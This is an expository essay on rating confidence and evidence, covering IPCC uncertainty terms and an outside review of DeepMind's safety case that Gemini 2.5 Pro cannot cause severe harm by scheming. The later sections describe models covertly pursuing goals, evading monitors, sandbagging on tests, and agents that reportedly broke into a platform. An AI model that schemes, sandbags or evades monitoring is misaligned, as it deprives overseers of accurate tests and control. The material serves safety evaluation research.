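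The UK guidance defines confidence as the "soundness and stability" of the basis for a probability. Analysts consider the information they have, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and volatile the situation is, and then rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. The rating therefore combines the quality of the evidence with the chance that the judgement will change. But analysts also explain in a statement where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how they could reduce it. This statement is probably more useful to a minister than the rating.

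### Whether officials can use the distinctions

In 2016, Friedman and Zeckhauser surveyed 223 military officers and civilian officials at the US National War College to test whether their three concepts affect decisions. Each person read three scenarios: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. In the hostage scenario, the chance that the hostages were in a certain compound was either 60% or 75%. Three statements, each with two versions, described how much reliable evidence the analysts had, how much they disagreed, and whether more investigation could change their assessment. The researchers randomly varied the probability and the version of each statement.

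Support for taking action depended on the probability, disagreement among the analysts, and whether the assessment could change. The effect of reliable evidence fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The next table shows how strongly officials favoured gathering more information before acting, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Further study could change the assessment | Further study would not change it much |
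|---|---|---|
| Significant disagreement | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Minimal disagreement | 5.19 | 4.31 |

When further study could change the assessment, officials wanted to wait whether or not the analysts disagreed. When it couldn't, disagreement raised their support for waiting by 0.70 points. This is odd if the only reason to wait is to learn more, though officials may have hoped that the analysts would come to agree.

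In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online each made ten political forecasts. They then rated how well they could defend each one with reliable information, how far reasonable people could disagree, and how much further study could change their answer. They gave all three the same confidence score only 17% of the time. The differences between the scores also depended on the question. For example, people thought their forecasts about whether Congress would pass gun control legislation were especially unlikely to change with more study.

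These results suggest that a single confidence level discards information that people can supply and use. But the officials in the first experiment read three plain sentences, one for each concept, so the experiment didn't test how they would have interpreted "moderate confidence".

### Whether one probability is enough

In classical decision theory, a decision-maker needs only one probability for an event. Suppose the town with the two flood models can spend €2 million on a barrier that would prevent a flood costing €20 million. With a 15% chance of a flood, the expected loss without the barrier is €3 million, so the town should build it. The decision is the same whether the 15% comes from long river records or from averaging the two models. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that most decision theorists consider it a mistake to be more reluctant to act on the average, as many people would be.

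The argument changes if the town can learn more before it decides. Suppose a quick survey costing €200,000 would show which model is right. If the true figure is 5%, the expected loss is €1 million, which is less than the €2 million cost of the barrier, so the town should not build. If it is 25%, the expected loss is €5 million, so the town should build. The two results are equally likely, so the average cost is €1.5 million, or €1.7 million including the survey, which is less than the cost of building straight away. If the 15% had come from long records that a survey couldn't improve on, the town would waste €200,000 by ordering one. The same probability therefore leads to different decisions, depending on what it is based on.

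A supporter of using only probabilities could rightly point out that this calculation didn't need a confidence level. A team that can provide the 5%, the 25% and the odds between them should do so. But often a team can't, and then it needs words to tell the town that the estimate could easily change.

Friedman and Zeckhauser see similar reasoning in the search for Osama bin Laden. When officials told President Obama in autumn 2010 that bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, he asked for more information. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance at 95%, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60%. By the following spring, officials had no practical way left to learn more, and each week of waiting increased the risk that the people in the compound would leave. Obama approved the raid. Bush's analysts were more certain about al-Kibar, but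 the reactor was years away from producing weapons-grade material, so Bush had time to keep studying it. These cases illustrate the argument but are limited as proof, because they differ in many other ways, including the risks of attacking another state's facility.

There is also a moral reason to report more than a probability. Courts tell juries not to convict on stereotypes or hearsay, even if these convince jurors that the defendant is probably guilty. A government that harms people based on an estimate may owe them evidence about their own case.

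The case for reporting both a probability and a confidence rating is stronger, but "medium confidence" without an explanation wouldn't help the town much, because it could mean either poor records that a survey could improve or a disagreement that no survey would settle. The town could act on a longer statement such as "About 15%, but a survey would probably move this to 5 or 25%".

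## How authors apply the ratings and how readers understand them

Reporting confidence as well as probability helps only if authors use the terms consistently and readers understand them as intended. Researchers have tested this by counting terms in IPCC reports, questioning authors, and asking members of the public to turn the IPCC's words into numbers.

### Ratings in the chapters and in the summaries

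Janzwood counted the rating terms in three IPCC special reports from 2018 and 2019, which cover 1.5°C of warming, land, and the oceans and ice. He counted them separately in the chapters, the chapters' executive summaries, and the summary for policymakers, which is the part most people read.

Summaries for policymakers now use more rating terms than they once did. Those in the 2007 assessment averaged 4.3 terms per page, while the land and ocean summaries had about 11. Confidence levels made up 79.4 to 98.5% of the terms in the three special report summaries. Evidence and agreement terms made up at most 1.5%, and the summary on 1.5°C had none, although authors still used them often in the chapters.

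Terms for weak evidence or low confidence were also fairly common in the chapters but almost absent from the summaries. Authors told Janzwood that space is short, and that governments ask why a summary includes findings its authors aren't sure of. The guidance encourages leaving these findings out to some extent, since it reserves low-confidence findings for areas of major concern. But someone who reads only the summary will think the research has fewer gaps than it does.

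Authors also often merged findings. Two related claims with separate ratings in a chapter might become one broader claim with a single rating in its executive summary. Suppose a team has high confidence that heat will cut maize yields in a region and medium confidence that it will cut wheat yields. If the summary says that heat will cut yields of both crops, the merged finding deserves medium confidence at best, because both parts have to be true. One of Janzwood's interviewees said their team took care to keep each merged rating clearly linked to the evidence in the chapter.

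Chapters of the same report differed a lot in how often they used the ratings. In the report on 1.5°C, chapter 3 contained 71% of the likelihood terms, and 42% of the authors with a background in Working Group I (physical science) worked on it. Two chapters had about twice as many terms per page as any other in their reports, because their authors had put ratings into large tables, using colours and symbols. Some authors also used "likely" in its everyday sense. This seems to be the case in a chapter of the land report, which said that large shifts in land use "will likely be necessary".

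### How authors choose a term

Janzwood then interviewed 12 authors from four chapters of the land and ocean reports, and two members of the IPCC Bureau, its elected scientific leadership. Only two of the 14 had worked on a Working Group I report, so physical scientists may have different views.

Most of the interviewees treated the grid of evidence and agreement as a conversion table, in which "limited evidence, high agreement" becomes "medium confidence", although the guidance has no such table. Two others thought a confidence level went further than the two ratings, because by giving one the authors took responsibility for the finding instead of just describing the literature. Some authors kept the evidence and agreement terms when a pair was hard to convert, while others used them throughout the chapter and converted them to confidence levels only for the summary.

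Interviewees also disagreed about how confidence relates to likelihood. Most thought a likelihood term expresses the result of a particular model or statistical analysis, and that authors must still judge whether to trust that result. One considered "very likely" and "very confident" practically equivalent. Another described glacier projections from relatively simple models, for which the team avoided likelihood terms and reported "medium confidence". The team had not done this consistently and wasn't sure that it should.

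Time pressure explains some of the inconsistency. Most authors do IPCC work on top of their normal jobs, often in the evenings and at weekends. Some teams wrote their sections first and added the ratings once they knew which findings would go into the executive summary. The head of one chapter strongly encouraged an author to end every section with a rated sentence. Janzwood thinks authors should stop adding ratings at the end, and he is right, because a team that rates its evidence before settling on its sentences can still change what it claims.

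### A survey of the authors

Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed authors working on the Sixth Assessment Report and its special reports in 2018. In all, 346 people opened the survey, but they could skip questions, and nearly half did not give their discipline.

Among physical scientists, 87% said they were familiar or very familiar with the guidance on confidence, compared with 73% of earth scientists and 64% of social scientists and engineers. Physical scientists also followed it most often, with 81% doing so always or very frequently, compared with about half of the life scientists, social scientists and engineers. But only 16 physical scientists answered, so if two fewer had said they were familiar with the guidance, the 87% would have been 75%.

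Some authors doubted that the terms suit their subject at all. One asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" Economists who use different theories may disagree about what matters in a policy, and a confidence level does little to explain the disagreement.

In one task, authors saw seven combinations of evidence and agreement and chose a confidence level for each, or said they would not give one. Their confidence rose with both ratings, slightly more with evidence, and agreement made a bigger difference when the evidence was robust. They seem to do something between averaging the two ratings and taking the lower one. With averaging, agreement would count the same whatever the evidence, while taking the lower rating would mean that agreement made no difference when evidence was limited.

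Under the guidance, authors should not give a confidence level when evidence is limited and agreement is low. This is one of the few firm rules in the grid, but 88% of survey respondents gave a level anyway. The survey supplied the evidence and agreement ratings, so it did not test whether authors would give the same ratings to the same studies.

In another task, authors gave probability ranges for "likely" and "very unlikely", each combined with high or medium confidence. Kause and colleagues checked whether each range fell entirely inside the IPCC's official range for that term.

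| Phrase | Official range | Answers entirely inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 66 to 100% | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 66 to 100% | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 0 to 10% | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 0 to 10% | 20% |

This is a strict test, since someone who answers 60 to 80% for "likely" fails it, but the people who took it write the reports. Among authors who identified with several disciplines, 8% got none of their eight answers inside the official range, compared with 29% of those who named only one.

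With "medium confidence", authors gave ranges that were about three percentage points wider and closer to 50%. Kause and colleagues think this conflicts with the proposal by Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, in which wider ranges go with higher confidence. The wider ranges alone could fit the proposal, because someone who learns that a range deserves only medium confidence may widen it until she trusts it more. But the authors also lowered the top end of the range for "likely", which widening would not do. They seem to have used the confidence level to discount the probability.

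The same doubt can count twice if authors who distrust a model write "likely" instead of "very likely", and readers who see "medium confidence" then lower the probability again.

### When governments approve the wording

The IPCC's 195 member governments meet to approve each summary for policymakers line by line. Janzwood's interviewees said these meetings rarely focus on specific rating terms. But in *Uncertainty*, O'Reilly describes delegates repeatedly arguing about the terms at the online meeting in July and August 2021 that approved the Working Group I summary for the Sixth Assessment.

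Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally" in the headline statement on human influence. India argued that confidence and likelihood differed for the atmosphere, the ocean and the land. The authors and the co-chair replied that the statement was a fact. Participants settled on a sentence that named the atmosphere, ocean and land instead of the "climate system". In another paragraph, Saudi Arabia opposed the word "dominant" because it wasn't one of the IPCC's defined terms.

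Germany, by contrast, asked why the summary called it "virtually certain" that land would continue to warm more than the ocean surface, rather than stating it as a fact. The authors replied that natural variations could hide the difference in the near term or at low levels of warming.

O'Reilly thinks some delegates used the terms to slow the meeting down and cast doubt on findings that were hard to quantify. She also suspects that authors have added more ratings because they expect delegates' questions. This would help explain why the number of terms per page has grown, but it is her interpretation and she doesn't test it. Some of the questions were still useful. Germany's, for example, drew out a reason for the rating that readers could not have guessed from the sentence.

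### How the public reads likelihood terms

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave the probability they thought the IPCC authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest probabilities that would fit the sentence.

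One group saw only the sentences. A second could also open the IPCC's table of terms and ranges at any time, as a careful reader might. A third saw the official numerical range next to each term in the sentence, and a fourth saw a narrower range within the official one.

The table helped a little. Excluding the phrase "more likely than not", 6% of the ranges given by people without the table fell entirely inside the official ones, compared with 14% of those given by people who had it. Printing the ranges in the sentences helped more. In the two groups that saw the ranges this way, 41% of best estimates were outside the official ranges, compared with 53% in the first two groups.

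| Term | Official range | Median estimate, words only in the sentence | Median estimate, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without the ranges, the typical reader gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same probability. The wording of the sentences may have contributed to this. The researchers had rewritten four sentences to have enough for each term, and three became double negatives. One said it was very unlikely that heat waves would *not* become more frequent. A reader who missed the "not" and expected more frequent heat waves might have given a high number.

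The width of the printed range also affected how people interpreted the term. The range of values they thought "very likely" could cover was typically 23 percentage points wide when they saw the official range, and 11 points wide when they saw the narrower range. Authors with good enough evidence for a precise range can therefore convey that precision.

A much larger survey supports the main result. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people took the IPCC's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the probability ranges beside the words improved understanding in all the samples and increased agreement between speakers of different languages. Translation can add to the misunderstanding. *Lost in translation*, a comparison of British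 and Chinese readers, found that the Chinese readers' interpretations varied more and were much further from the official meanings.

Budescu also suggests changing the ranges to match ordinary usage. He and three colleagues calculated new cut-offs from Americans' answers, then tested them on British and Australian answers. About 40% of the British and Australian answers fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the official ones. But the higher share came from changing the ranges, so it doesn't show that anyone understood the reports better. Readers might understand the new ranges more easily, but if "very likely" covered a wider range, authors would need another way to say that something has a 95% chance. Budescu proposes letting authors print a narrower range whenever they have the evidence for it.

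After the international survey came out in 2014, Verma, Howgego and Padma spoke to two IPCC authors, who disagreed about whether to change anything. Shreekant Gupta thought the IPCC should consider the results carefully. N. H. Ravindranath saw no need for change, saying that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and none had seriously objected. The lack of objections is weak evidence of understanding, because someone who misreads "very likely" as 70% has no reason to object. Budescu and colleagues call it an "illusion of communication" when people assume that everyone else understands a word as they do.

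### Confidence levels are harder to interpret

These experiments tested only likelihood terms, while most of the terms in recent special report summaries are confidence levels. Authors can print "66 to 100%" next to "likely", but "medium confidence" has no numerical range. Kause and colleagues cite earlier experiments suggesting that a confidence level can change how probable people think an event is. Their own survey found this effect among authors, and it could easily occur among people who have never read the guidance.

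Readers may also be unable to tell which claim a confidence level applies to. Future Earth's 2014 commentary *Medium confusion* gives an example from that year's Working Group II summary. One sentence says that the warming needed to trigger tipping points remains uncertain, but that the risk of crossing several of them rises with temperature. It ends with "medium confidence", which could apply to the whole sentence or only to the claim that the risk rises. Splitting the sentence in two could have avoided the problem.

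### Few checks against later findings

The ratings could be wrong even if everyone understood them. Few studies have checked IPCC ratings against what researchers later found. Herrando-Pérez et al. (2019) argue that the IPCC's uncertainty language makes its reports too conservative, but they base this on an overview of the language rather than a count of how findings turned out.

The likelihood scale would make such a count hard to interpret, because "likely" officially covers any probability from 66 to 100%. Suppose researchers checked 200 old findings rated "likely" and 194 (97%) had turned out to be true. The ratings would fit the range, but the authors would have been far too cautious, since "very likely" would have fitted as well and told readers more. The ratings would also fit the range if only 140 findings (70%) were true.

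The findings would not be independent either. Many rest on the same climate models, so one mistake could make dozens of them wrong together.

Confidence levels no longer have numbers, so researchers could check only whether findings with higher confidence hold up more often, for example those with very high confidence compared with those with medium confidence. The 2007 report allows a better test, because its confidence levels still had numbers and some of the dates it gives have passed. Researchers would first have to discard the statements that are too vague to refute.

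### Guidance for the Seventh Assessment

As of February 2026, the IPCC was still using the 2010 guidance. *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for an IPCC workshop that month, cites the guidance as the basis for confidence statements. The IPCC has not endorsed the briefing. One aim of the workshop was to recommend how systematic reviews could strengthen assessments of uncertainty.

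Governments are supposed to review the IPCC's general principles and procedures every five years, and that review is also due, but writing has already begun. According to the IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026), Working Group I had a rough first draft of its chapters on 6 February, four days before the workshop opened. Any new guidance would reach authors partway through their work. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that governments failed in October, for the sixth time in a row, to agree on a publication timeline, so there may be more time than planned.

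### Fixing the scheme or its use

Better training could help authors avoid mistakes the guidance already warns against, such as giving a confidence level when evidence is limited and agreement is low. Janzwood suggests exercises with examples from each author's field, and an extra editor to check the terms in each chapter. These measures should also reduce the accidental use of "likely" where the author doesn't mean it as a rating.

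Training can't teach authors rules that the guidance lacks, such as how to convert evidence and agreement into a confidence level. Janzwood proposes that each chapter team choose its own conversion rule at the start, follow it throughout and publish it. This would make each chapter consistent, but the meaning of "medium confidence" could still differ between chapters. He also wants the guidance to say that likelihood terms report the result of a particular analysis, and that authors should use them only if they have high confidence in the quality of that analysis. A separate confidence level would then describe the finding itself, which would settle the glacier team's question.

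Both the guidance and the way authors apply it keep low-confidence findings out of the summary, and an editor who checks terms would not fix this. To restore the findings, the IPCC would have to set aside space there for important things that researchers don't know.

Printing the ranges next to likelihood terms is the only one of these remedies with good experimental support. It takes little effort and the IPCC should do it, even though many readers will still misjudge the terms. Training, extra editors and conversion rules remain proposals, as does Miersch and colleagues' framework for basing confidence levels on systematic reviews.

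The IPCC could test several of them at its own meetings. The first joint meeting of authors for the Seventh Assessment, in Paris in December 2025, had 650 participants. At a meeting that size, organisers could give twenty small groups the same set of studies, give half of them training or a conversion rule, and see whether those groups agreed more closely on a confidence level than the others did.

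## Rating the evidence in a published AI safety case

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published an argument that its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. An outside team reviewed the argument and rated its evidence in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, April 2026). Stephen Barrett, who led the team, was also the first author of the 2025 proposal for reporting confidence to executives. Robin Bloomfield, one of the two creators of Assurance 2.0, helped design the review. The methods therefore got a favourable trial, because the people applying them knew them well.

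### DeepMind's argument

The argument has two branches. In the first, DeepMind claims that a misaligned model (one whose goals differ from its developers') would need two abilities to cause severe harm. It would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, so that it could act without its overseers noticing, and it would need basic situational awareness, the ability to discover and use facts about itself and its surroundings. In the second, DeepMind claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. If both claims are right, the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its goals are, so DeepMind doesn't have to prove that the goals are good, which would be harder.

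DeepMind supports the first branch with published research and a comparison with human employees. It argues that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, and that an AI system under similar oversight would have to be just as skilled to succeed.

The second branch rests on two sets of tests. Five tests of stealth had the model attempt tasks such as covering up an action or getting past a monitor, and DeepMind compared the model's results with people's. Eleven tests of situational awareness checked whether the model would find and use facts about its own setup when a task required them.

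Good test results would be weak evidence of safety if the first branch were wrong. The reviewers thought a model with stealth but no situational awareness might get the information it needs from its instructions, and that one with situational awareness but no stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight.

### How the reviewers worked

Six people each worked on the review about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and was able to comment on a draft near the end.

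Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts, much as the IPCC advises its authors to do before a discussion. At this stage, the reviewers collectively spotted many of the problems they later worked out in detail. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety assurance found more.

The reviewers had trouble establishing what DeepMind was claiming. The safety case did not define "severe harm", so they defined it as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. DeepMind limited its argument to "internal deployment", but this could mean use within the laboratory or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether "the model" included the tools, memory and other software that would surround it in practice. Nobody can judge how well a test predicts a model's behaviour in deployment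 without knowing what that deployment involves.

### Five categories and three questions

For each claim, two of the reviewers compared how expected the evidence would be if the claim were true with how expected it would be if the claim were false. This is the comparison a likelihood ratio expresses as a number, but the reviewers chose one of five categories: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation. The categories describe how much the evidence supports a claim, not how probable the claim is.

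The reviewers chose a category by asking whether the test measures the ability in question, whether the model clearly failed the test, and whether that failure carries over to real use.

Suppose a prison governor wants to show that an inmate can't pick the lock on his cell. She gives him a padlock and a paper clip, and he fails to open it within ten minutes. The test is flawed if the padlock works differently from the cell lock, and the result is less clear if he came close to opening it. Even if he failed completely, he had a good reason to fail on purpose, and he might succeed in his cell with a better tool and a month to try.

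The reviewers reached these verdicts:

| Question | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Does the test capture the ability? | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |
| Did the model clearly fail it? | Moderate confirmation | Moderate confirmation |
| Does the failure carry over to real use? | Weak confirmation | Weak confirmation |

The evidence therefore gave moderate support to the narrow claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks and did not reliably show the kind of situational awareness those tasks measured. It gave only weak support to the claims that matter for deployment, namely that the model lacks the stealth and situational awareness it would need to cause harm in real use.

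Two of the five stealth tests provided most of the support, because they required the model to conceal something or evade a monitor. A third required a long plan, so a model could fail it by being bad at planning. The other two depended heavily on things other than stealth, such as persuasion or time pressure on the human user. The reviewers were not entirely consistent about these two, treating the results as little evidence either way in one appendix and as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim in another.

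The comparison with humans was also shaky. DeepMind had tested few people and warned readers not to rely too much on their scores. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the reviewers and others, reports that the comparison gave the opposite result on two of the five tests.

Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests were versions of one problem, in which the model had to notice that a setting was preventing it from finishing its task. The reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests, because the extra versions added much less evidence than separate tests would have. A model could also fail all nine because it gave up easily or used its tools badly, even if it understood its situation.

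Both sets of results were hard to apply to real use for similar reasons. DeepMind mainly tested the model by itself, and most of the awareness tests lasted a single session, whereas an employee's AI assistant might have access to internal documents and remember what it learned last week. A model capable of scheming might also deliberately do badly on a test of scheming, which researchers call sandbagging. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility, but the reviewers found no measures to rule it out.

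### Why the reviewers gave no numbers

The reviewers decided against reporting likelihood ratios because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They also thought the main disputes were about what the tests measured and whether the results would carry over, which more precise arithmetic wouldn't settle.

The likelihood ratio would depend heavily on a guess. Suppose, for illustration, that a model that lacks the stealth it would need at work has a 95% chance of failing the tests. To get the ratio, the reviewers would also need the chance that a model *with* that stealth would fail them, perhaps because it had no access to its usual tools or was sandbagging.

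| Chance that a capable model fails anyway | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the model lacks the stealth, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.2 | 76% |
| 60% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 90% | 1.06 | 51% |

An engineer can measure how often an X-ray misses a cracked weld by cutting open a few hundred welds. There was no comparable collection of models known to be capable of scheming, so no one could measure how often the evaluations would miss one, and a reader could defend any of these rows.

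Rating evidence in words still involves a guess, because someone who calls evidence "weak" must have some idea of how often a capable model would fail. The reviewers also set no boundaries between their categories. Only two people rated the evidence, and they don't report whether they would have reached the same ratings separately. Another pair might have called some of the weak evidence moderate. The scale has three grades of confirmation but only one of disconfirmation, so raters can't use it to distinguish a result that counts slightly against the claim from one that refutes it.

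The two reviewers found the process valuable because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, and they recommend it to other reviewers who have the time. But they said its outputs were "not directly useful". This seems right, because DeepMind could act on the finding that nine tests posed the same problem, but it couldn't work out what to fix from a verdict of "weak confirmation".

The reviewers also did not combine the verdicts into an overall level of confidence in DeepMind's main claim. Under Assurance 2.0, assessing confidence makes most sense once a case is logically sound and its defeaters have been dealt with, and the reviewers thought this case was far from that point.

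### An "expert consensus" with two sources

The reviewers also checked the evidence for the first branch. One of its premises was that a misaligned model would need at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. DeepMind had labelled this premise "expert consensus" and cited two sources for it.

The first was a 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra, which describes how a model might develop unintended goals during training and then deceive its overseers by reasoning about its circumstances. This supports the view that deliberate scheming requires some situational awareness, but Cotra doesn't establish how much or how to measure it.

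The second was a paper by Richard Ngo and two colleagues, first presented at a conference in 2024. They argue that situational awareness helps a model deceive people, but they also discuss failures that don't require it, such as a model finding an unintended way to score well on its task or learning the wrong goal from its training. DeepMind cited the argument about deception but didn't mention these other failures.

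DeepMind cited three more papers to show that researchers disagree about the level and type of awareness required. Two of them are mainly about measuring situational awareness and give no threshold at which it becomes dangerous. The reviewers concluded that all these sources support at most the weaker claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

An IPCC author would have to separate what the experts agreed on from what they didn't. Here, the sources largely agreed that situational awareness matters but disagreed about how much of it a model needs to be dangerous. DeepMind's argument depended on the second question, because its tests could show only that the model fell short of some particular level. By using the word "consensus", DeepMind treated agreement on the first question as agreement on the second.

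A short traceable account would have made it hard to describe the evidence as "expert consensus". It could have read: "Two sources support the view that deliberate scheming requires some situational awareness. One of them also describes harmful failures that do not require it. Researchers disagree about the minimum level required." The account would also have shown that DeepMind inferred the agreement from a handful of publications, without asking a panel of experts.

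The reviewers could catch the error because DeepMind named its sources. An executive who saw only an agreement rating of "high" could not have caught it.

DeepMind's related premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm had a similar problem. DeepMind described its evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees, with no formal threat model or worked examples.

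They offered two counterexamples in which serious harm did not require exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

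The Knight Capital loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike incident is the better example. It was an accident, while DeepMind's argument is about deliberate sabotage, but a saboteur with access to the same update system might have done similar damage. That is enough to put the premise in doubt, although it doesn't show how easily an AI system could get such access.

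### Research paper or release decision

The reviewers judged the safety case by the standards they would apply to a decision to deploy a model, though they weren't sure that DeepMind had used it for such a decision. Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, the published summary of its safety tests, cited the case, which suggests that the case played some part in the release. But the September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's policy on severe AI risks, described its own approach to misalignment as exploratory and the relevant capability levels as illustrative. It gave no explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

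If the paper was exploratory research, some of the criticism is too harsh. Researchers trying out a new kind of argument don't need a complete list of hazards or a description of every team that will use the model. The ratings of the evidence would stay the same, however, because the paper's purpose doesn't change how well the tests predict behaviour at work. The purpose affects only whether weak confirmation is good enough.

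The reviewers also called the evaluations thoughtful, commended DeepMind for releasing them publicly, and found the argument unusually explicit compared with most published justifications for deploying frontier models. DeepMind itself had raised about half of the doubts they listed. They thought it was wrong to say that the case would hold for the near future without explaining why the remaining risks were acceptable. They worried that criticism like theirs might discourage other companies from publishing anything, which would make those companies harder to criticise.

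DeepMind intended the case to cover only the model's immediate successors, within four months, and that period ended well before the review appeared. The paper still matters as an example for later cases. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a new version published ten days before the date on the review, cites the paper in its definition of a safety case. The new version also drops the separate "exploratory" category for misalignment and sets a level of stealth and situational awareness at which Google will start to assess the remaining risk periodically.

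In the follow-up by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, four people played the staff of an imaginary robot maker that wanted Gemini 2.5 to write code for robots that work alongside people. They hoped to reuse DeepMind's safety case as one component of their own, but ran into several problems. DeepMind had assumed that its own oversight would be in place, but a customer doesn't get that oversight with the model. The robot maker also wanted to keep losses below $10 million, a hundredth of the threshold the reviewers had assumed for severe harm. The team eventually changed the decision from whether to use the model to whether to invest in better controls and more evidence.

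They concluded that DeepMind's case was arguably not an inability argument, because it relied so much on people watching the model. They also doubted that inability arguments will remain viable for the most capable systems, citing the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Barrett and Bloomfield worked on both the review and the follow-up, so the follow-up is not independent confirmation.

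### The safety engineers' objection

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue more generally that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but little of the method. All three are researchers at the University of York, which has long worked on safety cases. They don't discuss DeepMind's scheming case, but much of their criticism applies to it.

Supporters of AI safety cases often cite the use of safety cases in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues reply that this is a good reason to adopt them only if the AI versions work in a similar way. Otherwise, they say, the record of the older industries is irrelevant, and developers should call what they produce something else.

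Feakins and colleagues see timing as the main difference between safety cases in older industries and those for AI. In the older industries, engineers begin the safety case when they start designing the system and maintain it until the system is taken out of service. AI researchers have mostly written theirs for deployment, when the model already exists. An aircraft engine is safe because its designers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds into it are only one part of the argument for its safety. Feakins and colleagues think that many AI safety cases amount to a claim that the developer tested the finished model and found nothing wrong.

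They also object when authors attach evidence directly to a claim without explaining why it supports the claim, and give an example from a published template for a cyber safety case. DeepMind's reviewers found the same fault in the scheming case. This is a serious fault for anyone rating evidence, because the missing explanation is where an author would have to say why a model that fails a laboratory test can't do the same task in real use.

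Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative safety case that covers two dangers: a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals, and one that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, they call for evidence from development, deployment and afterwards. For example, a developer might show that it removed dangerous material from the training data, tested its safeguards, and kept monitoring the model after release.

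This would add more types of evidence, one of the things IPCC authors look for. DeepMind relied almost entirely on behavioural tests, and a sandbagging model could have defeated many of them at once. A record of what its developers did before training it would have been harder for the model to alter.

But records of development may be less informative for AI than for engines. An engineer can calculate how a thicker blade will respond to a bird strike, but AI developers can't predict nearly as well which abilities a model will acquire from training, so they have to test for them. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not transfer to AI systems. They also don't rate the strength of the evidence in their sketch, so it doesn't show how much a training record should count compared with a failed stealth test.

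Others doubt that developers should write safety cases at all. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that companies should concentrate on collecting evidence about risks, because having to argue for safety has bad effects on how people think. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting such evidence throughout development. The DeepMind example partly supports both views. Its authors listed many of their own doubts, as Greenblatt would want, but they were also writing to support the conclusion that the model was safe, and the doubts didn't change that conclusion.

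Google's 2026 framework partly meets what the York researchers want. Google says it manages risks throughout a model's development and may update a safety case after an incident. But the framework requires a safety case only when a model has reached one of its critical capability levels, and the new level for stealth and situational awareness isn't one of them.

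## Calculating confidence in a safety case's main claim

The team that reviewed DeepMind's scheming case gave no overall level of confidence because the argument still had gaps. Assurance 2.0 has formulas that turn estimates for the parts of a safety case into a probabilistic confidence in its top-level claim. In 2025, Barrett and colleagues tried two of them on a small piece of a cyber safety case and got about 0.2 from one and 0 from the other. Bloomfield and Rushby have since stopped recommending either formula for general use.

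### What comes before the numbers

A developer using Assurance 2.0 starts by checking that every step of the argument is logically valid and that the evidence for each leaf claim is strong enough. If the developer splits a claim by hazard, for instance, it needs a side-claim that its list of hazards is complete. If it suspects a gap it can't fill yet, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a side-claim called "something missing here", with no evidence under it, as a reminder.

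Checking the logic often changes the wording of a claim. In one example, a developer cites a report that its software "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures, so the claim has to be changed to say that the software passed N tests in a row, with no failures at any other time.

The next step is to search for defeaters. People who write a safety case want to reach its conclusion, so they are poorly suited to finding its flaws. Barrett and colleagues recommend criticism from the team, then from colleagues who did not work on the case, and then from outsiders. They cite a case in which outside reviewers of a missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved said the reviewers found it partly because they were not set on confirming that the system was safe.

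Barrett and colleagues suggest starting with the defeaters that are most likely to be right and easiest to investigate, so that a developer finds out early if its case is going to fail.

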